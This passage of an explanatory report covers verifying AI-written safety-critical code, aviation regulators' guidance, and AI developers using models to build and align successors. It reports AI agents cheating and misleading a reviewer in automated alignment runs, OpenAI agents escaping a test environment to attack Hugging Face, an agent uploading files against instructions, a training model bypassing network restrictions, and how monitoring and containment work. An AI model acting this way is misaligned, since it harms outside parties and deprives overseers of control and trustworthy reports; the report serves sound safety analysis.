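Conventional code generators also support this reply. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) concerns Copilot, a language for writing runtime monitors that is unrelated to the AI assistant of the same name. A program translates each monitor into C without using a language model. The program's recorded faults include C code that reads beyond the end of a buffer, code that does not compile and code whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined. The paper's approach is to prove that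 each piece of generated code matches its monitor, which is just as useful whether or not the generator is reliable.

The reply is convincing when verification covers everything that matters, but reviews and tests find only some of the faults. Suppose engineers introduce 10 faults per 1,000 lines and the checks find 95% of them, which leaves one fault in every 2,000 lines. If a model introduces 20 and the checks are equally effective, twice as many faults reach the product. The number of faults the author introduces therefore still matters, except where a proof or an exhaustive test would catch them all.

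The checks may also be less effective on a model's code. Nouri and colleagues warn that a model may choose an unsuitable driving strategy that a human reviewer does not easily notice. Reviewers are used to human programmers' mistakes, and they tend to trust automated drafts of code as well as of hazard lists. The researchers therefore compiled a catalogue of the models' typical failures for reviewers.

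They also propose generating code quickly and eliminating bad versions quickly, so that reviewers do not spend time on programs that fail to compile or crash in simulation. This should save effort, but the faults left for reviewers are the ones that the automatic tests could not find. A reviewer who sees ten clean programs in a row may conclude that the model is reliable, when the filter has removed its obvious failures.

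Models can also write code faster than engineers can review it. If an engineer can properly review 100 lines an hour and a model writes 5,000 lines in a minute, the review takes 50 hours. The company then has to wait, hire more reviewers or accept a less thorough review. A less thorough review is the cheapest option, but it is the only one that undermines the safety argument.

### What aviation regulators say

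EASA (2026) endorsed the principle of verified output in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Under its approach, an AI tool may not need qualification if its output is "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

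The words "fully" and "independently" rule out two of the three ways of checking the braking function. Tests by the same model are not independent, and skipping the review leaves the verification incomplete unless the tool that replaces it is qualified. EASA does not say how a company could qualify a language model. The paper describes an approach for international discussion, so it creates no binding rule.

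More detailed European guidance may follow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides on EASA's plans for 2024 to 2027, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work, alongside rulemaking and extending the guidance to more kinds of AI.

Companies must infer the US position from general rules. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), they should satisfy all the DO-178C objectives for the software's level and, where applicable, those of DO-330. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA document as far as practicable, so a company that writes avionics code with a model will probably face much the same requirements in the US and Europe.

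In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA acknowledged that its existing documents were not written with the use of AI in development in mind, but said they were general enough to apply. It was more optimistic about language models than most of the experiments above would justify. It thought that using them to automate development and testing might provide more assurance than manual work, because people also make mistakes. In the longer term, it hoped that one model might read all the material about an aircraft and find gaps in the safety reports. Under DO-178C, such a model would be a checker, and any company that used it to replace a human review would have to qualify it.

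The FAA does not appear to have issued anything more specific for manufacturers. *BWB and AI* (2026), by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, says that no FAA rule or advisory circular covers AI-based aircraft design. In the consultancy's view, AI-generated designs would have to meet the existing safety and validation requirements and could not replace engineering judgement. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to the agency's own employees and contractors.

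International standards may fill part of the gap. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft of ISO 22440, the successor to TR 5469, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, the aviation standard for machine learning. Until such guidance is available, the one clear route for a company that wants to use a language model for DAL A or ASIL D code is to verify everything the model writes as if the author were unknown.

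## AI developers using their own models to build the next ones

AI developers now use their models to write training software, run experiments and review code for the next model. When a language model writes braking code, engineers can compare the result with what brakes are supposed to do, but nobody has a complete specification of how the next AI model should behave. The current model and the next one are also closely related, so they may share weaknesses.

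### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

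The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from conventional code generators. It measures only who wrote the lines, and people still choose which problems to work on. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when choosing goals.

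Anthropic reported all these figures itself. It also used Claude to judge Claude's coding sessions, and by that measure 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded in May. In another test, a Claude judge compared models' suggestions with researchers' decisions at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, and preferred the best model's suggestion in 64% of cases. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour Claude. It could still overlook mistakes that all Claude models tend to make.

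Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers too. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, notes that the company published the June account while preparing to sell shares to the public.

Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers review code as well, but Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

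### Agents that search for safer training methods

Developers also want to automate alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. The original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader.

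The agents worked on problems including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and concealed uncertainty. They also worked on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model processes).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results but were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

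On each benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If the original model was honest in 60% of cases and the trained one in 80%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so an agent could not score well by improving results on some benchmarks and neglecting another. For example, a method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of the gaps would score 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%.

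The scoring program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. This rule is more lenient than the one for Fibresolve's update, where the company had to show that any loss was small. Under the scoring program's rule, a real loss could go unnoticed if the test was small.

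For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then chose a leading method for each failure and found that it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The chosen methods also reduced nearly all the failures when tested with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the agents merely learned to pass particular benchmarks.

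### Why the comparison with people is not direct

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

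Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, many of which built on earlier ones. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem with a small change.

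Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the result, as with repeated updates to a medical device. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would typically score about 5 points too high. That cannot explain a 65-point difference on deception, but the chance to learn from 150 attempts might explain it. A fairer test would also let people run experiments and revise their methods. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

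They think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that people may contribute more by deciding what to measure than by proposing training methods.

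Success on a well-defined task may not carry over to production models. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents recovered 97% of the possible performance gain, compared with 23% for two people working for about a week. But Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

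### How an error reaches the next model

In the experiment most relevant to safety assurance, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

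However, Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among its solutions. The 65% therefore shows that Sonnet 5 could find data that satisfied the audit, but it is weaker evidence of how the new model would behave elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it trained GPT-4o on user ratings and then relied on user ratings to test it.

A mistake can also affect both training and testing. Suppose a model writes the grading program for its successor, and the program wrongly counts polite evasions as honest answers. Training will then reward evasions. If the developer uses the same program for the release test, the successor will pass. It may then repeat the mistake when it writes the next grading program.

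Using a second copy of the model to review its code may not help much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model introduces a serious fault in 10 of every 1,000 code changes. An independent reviewer who misses 10% of the faults would let one through. A copy of the model might miss 60%, because it misunderstands the same things, and would let six through. A third copy would probably miss most of those six as well.

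Chen and colleagues reported cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, but the agents ran on the same model, so the true rate could be higher if Opus 4.8 fails to recognise some forms of cheating.

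*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such errors could be dangerous even if no model deliberately sabotages the research. A developer knows it has a problem if its agents fail to find a way to align the next model, but it may confidently release an unsafe model if their work looks convincing and contains a critical error.

The summary published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four reasons why automated research may have more of these errors than human research:

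- Optimisation removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch.
- Agents may make mistakes unlike those of people.
- Their solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot evaluate.
- Models with the same weights, data or training may make the same mistakes.

This criticism applies most strongly to research without a clear test of success. Chen and colleagues agree, and they chose failures that already had benchmarks partly because that work is safer to automate. Their results therefore do not refute Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic also accepts that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more common and less understood as models build their successors. The experiment with Sonnet 5 covered only one such step, so it cannot show whether errors build up over several.

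A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some tests independent of its own models. People could write those tests, or another company's model could grade them, and the agents should never see the scores. If an agent's method improved results on every other test but not on these, the developer would have reason to suspect a shared error.

### Harm during development

Tool qualification is based on the idea that a tool can do harm only through the product. This makes sense for a compiler, which cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses the program it produced. That idea does not cover an agent that can act on other computers while engineers are still developing or testing it.

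In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model had not been released, so even a perfect pre-release assessment would have come too late to prevent the attack.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the June decision, which is important evidence of how well people supervised the agents.

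Other tests and internal uses have gone wrong. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports Anthropic's finding that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, an OpenAI agent was told to use only local files but uploaded some of them to the public internet in April 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

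The risk processes in OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 applied to models it had deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models also posed growing risks. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

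### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before further training

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models).

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as development. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases more traditionally, in terms of deployment in a given context. For training, that context would be the developer's own computers and everything the model could reach from them.

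*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses several kinds of argument a developer could use. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, but this becomes harder to defend as models get better at cyberattacks. Another is that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. OpenAI's guidelines rely heavily on such measures and on training that makes harmful behaviour less likely. The table arranges the main practices reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* under the claims a safety case would need.

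| Claim | Practices in OpenAI's guidelines | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt harm | Avoid rewarding cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, track whether the model recognises tests | It also behaves well when it does not know that it is being tested |
| The model could not get out | Have versions of the model from the current training run attack the isolated environment, then close the gaps | The environment will also hold the stronger model that further training produces |
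| Someone would stop the model in time | Monitor live, alert the person on call, pause the run automatically | The pause comes before serious harm |

OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them, which would help investigators after an incident.

The middle row of the table is particularly difficult for a model in training. A containment test passed on Monday may no longer be valid on Friday if the model has become better at escaping. The safety case would have to state how much further training the evidence covers and when the developer must repeat the test. OpenAI acknowledges that new capabilities create unexpected complexity, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

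A safety argument that relies on monitoring would need to be specific about timing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a possible problem. Staff would then have another 30 minutes to decide whether a likely serious violation was a false alarm before they had to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. A safety case would have to show that the agent could do no serious harm in that time, just as an aircraft's monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the aircraft reaches a dangerous angle.

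OpenAI can now stop a model's output faster, within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Most of the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. An automatic pause would shorten that delay but could interrupt many harmless runs.

OpenAI's guidelines call for monitoring that misses few harmful actions (high recall). Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who have seen a hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alert even when it is correct. A safety case would therefore need evidence about how staff respond to alerts as well as about the monitor's accuracy.

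The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a frontier model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework to codify its practices. A list of good practices does not establish how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could follow the same list and still disagree about whether to continue.

### What changed by November

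In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. During training, when it is less certain how the model will behave, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring. It also believes frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break through the isolation.

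On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access, ITHome reports. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident came about a month after OpenAI had announced tighter isolation in August, and before the September proposal, which includes testing that isolation. A safety case should therefore include evidence that the controls work in practice.

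OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both belong to the organisation whose models they judge, whereas a notified body for machinery must be independent of the manufacturer. To provide a similar check, outside assessors would need access to the safety cases and the evidence behind them.

### Positions on slowing down

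Safety cases would slow development, at least until companies learn to produce them efficiently. OpenAI says its new requirements already delay releases. Its extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. A company that skips this work could gain an advantage.

Anthropic supports having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expects it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would achieve much less. It has also published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical scenario in which developers cannot rule out that their model deliberately underperforms in tests or undermines monitoring. Any safety argument that relies mainly on the model's test results would be difficult to make in that scenario.

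OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to define what counts as high-quality evidence. This would make it harder for each developer to set its own standard of proof.

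The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's Elon Musk have signalled support for a slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. US President Donald Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks oppose a slowdown and argue that AI does not need new laws or regulations to be safe. A slowdown would be difficult to enforce even if they changed their minds because, as Anthropic points out, training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.
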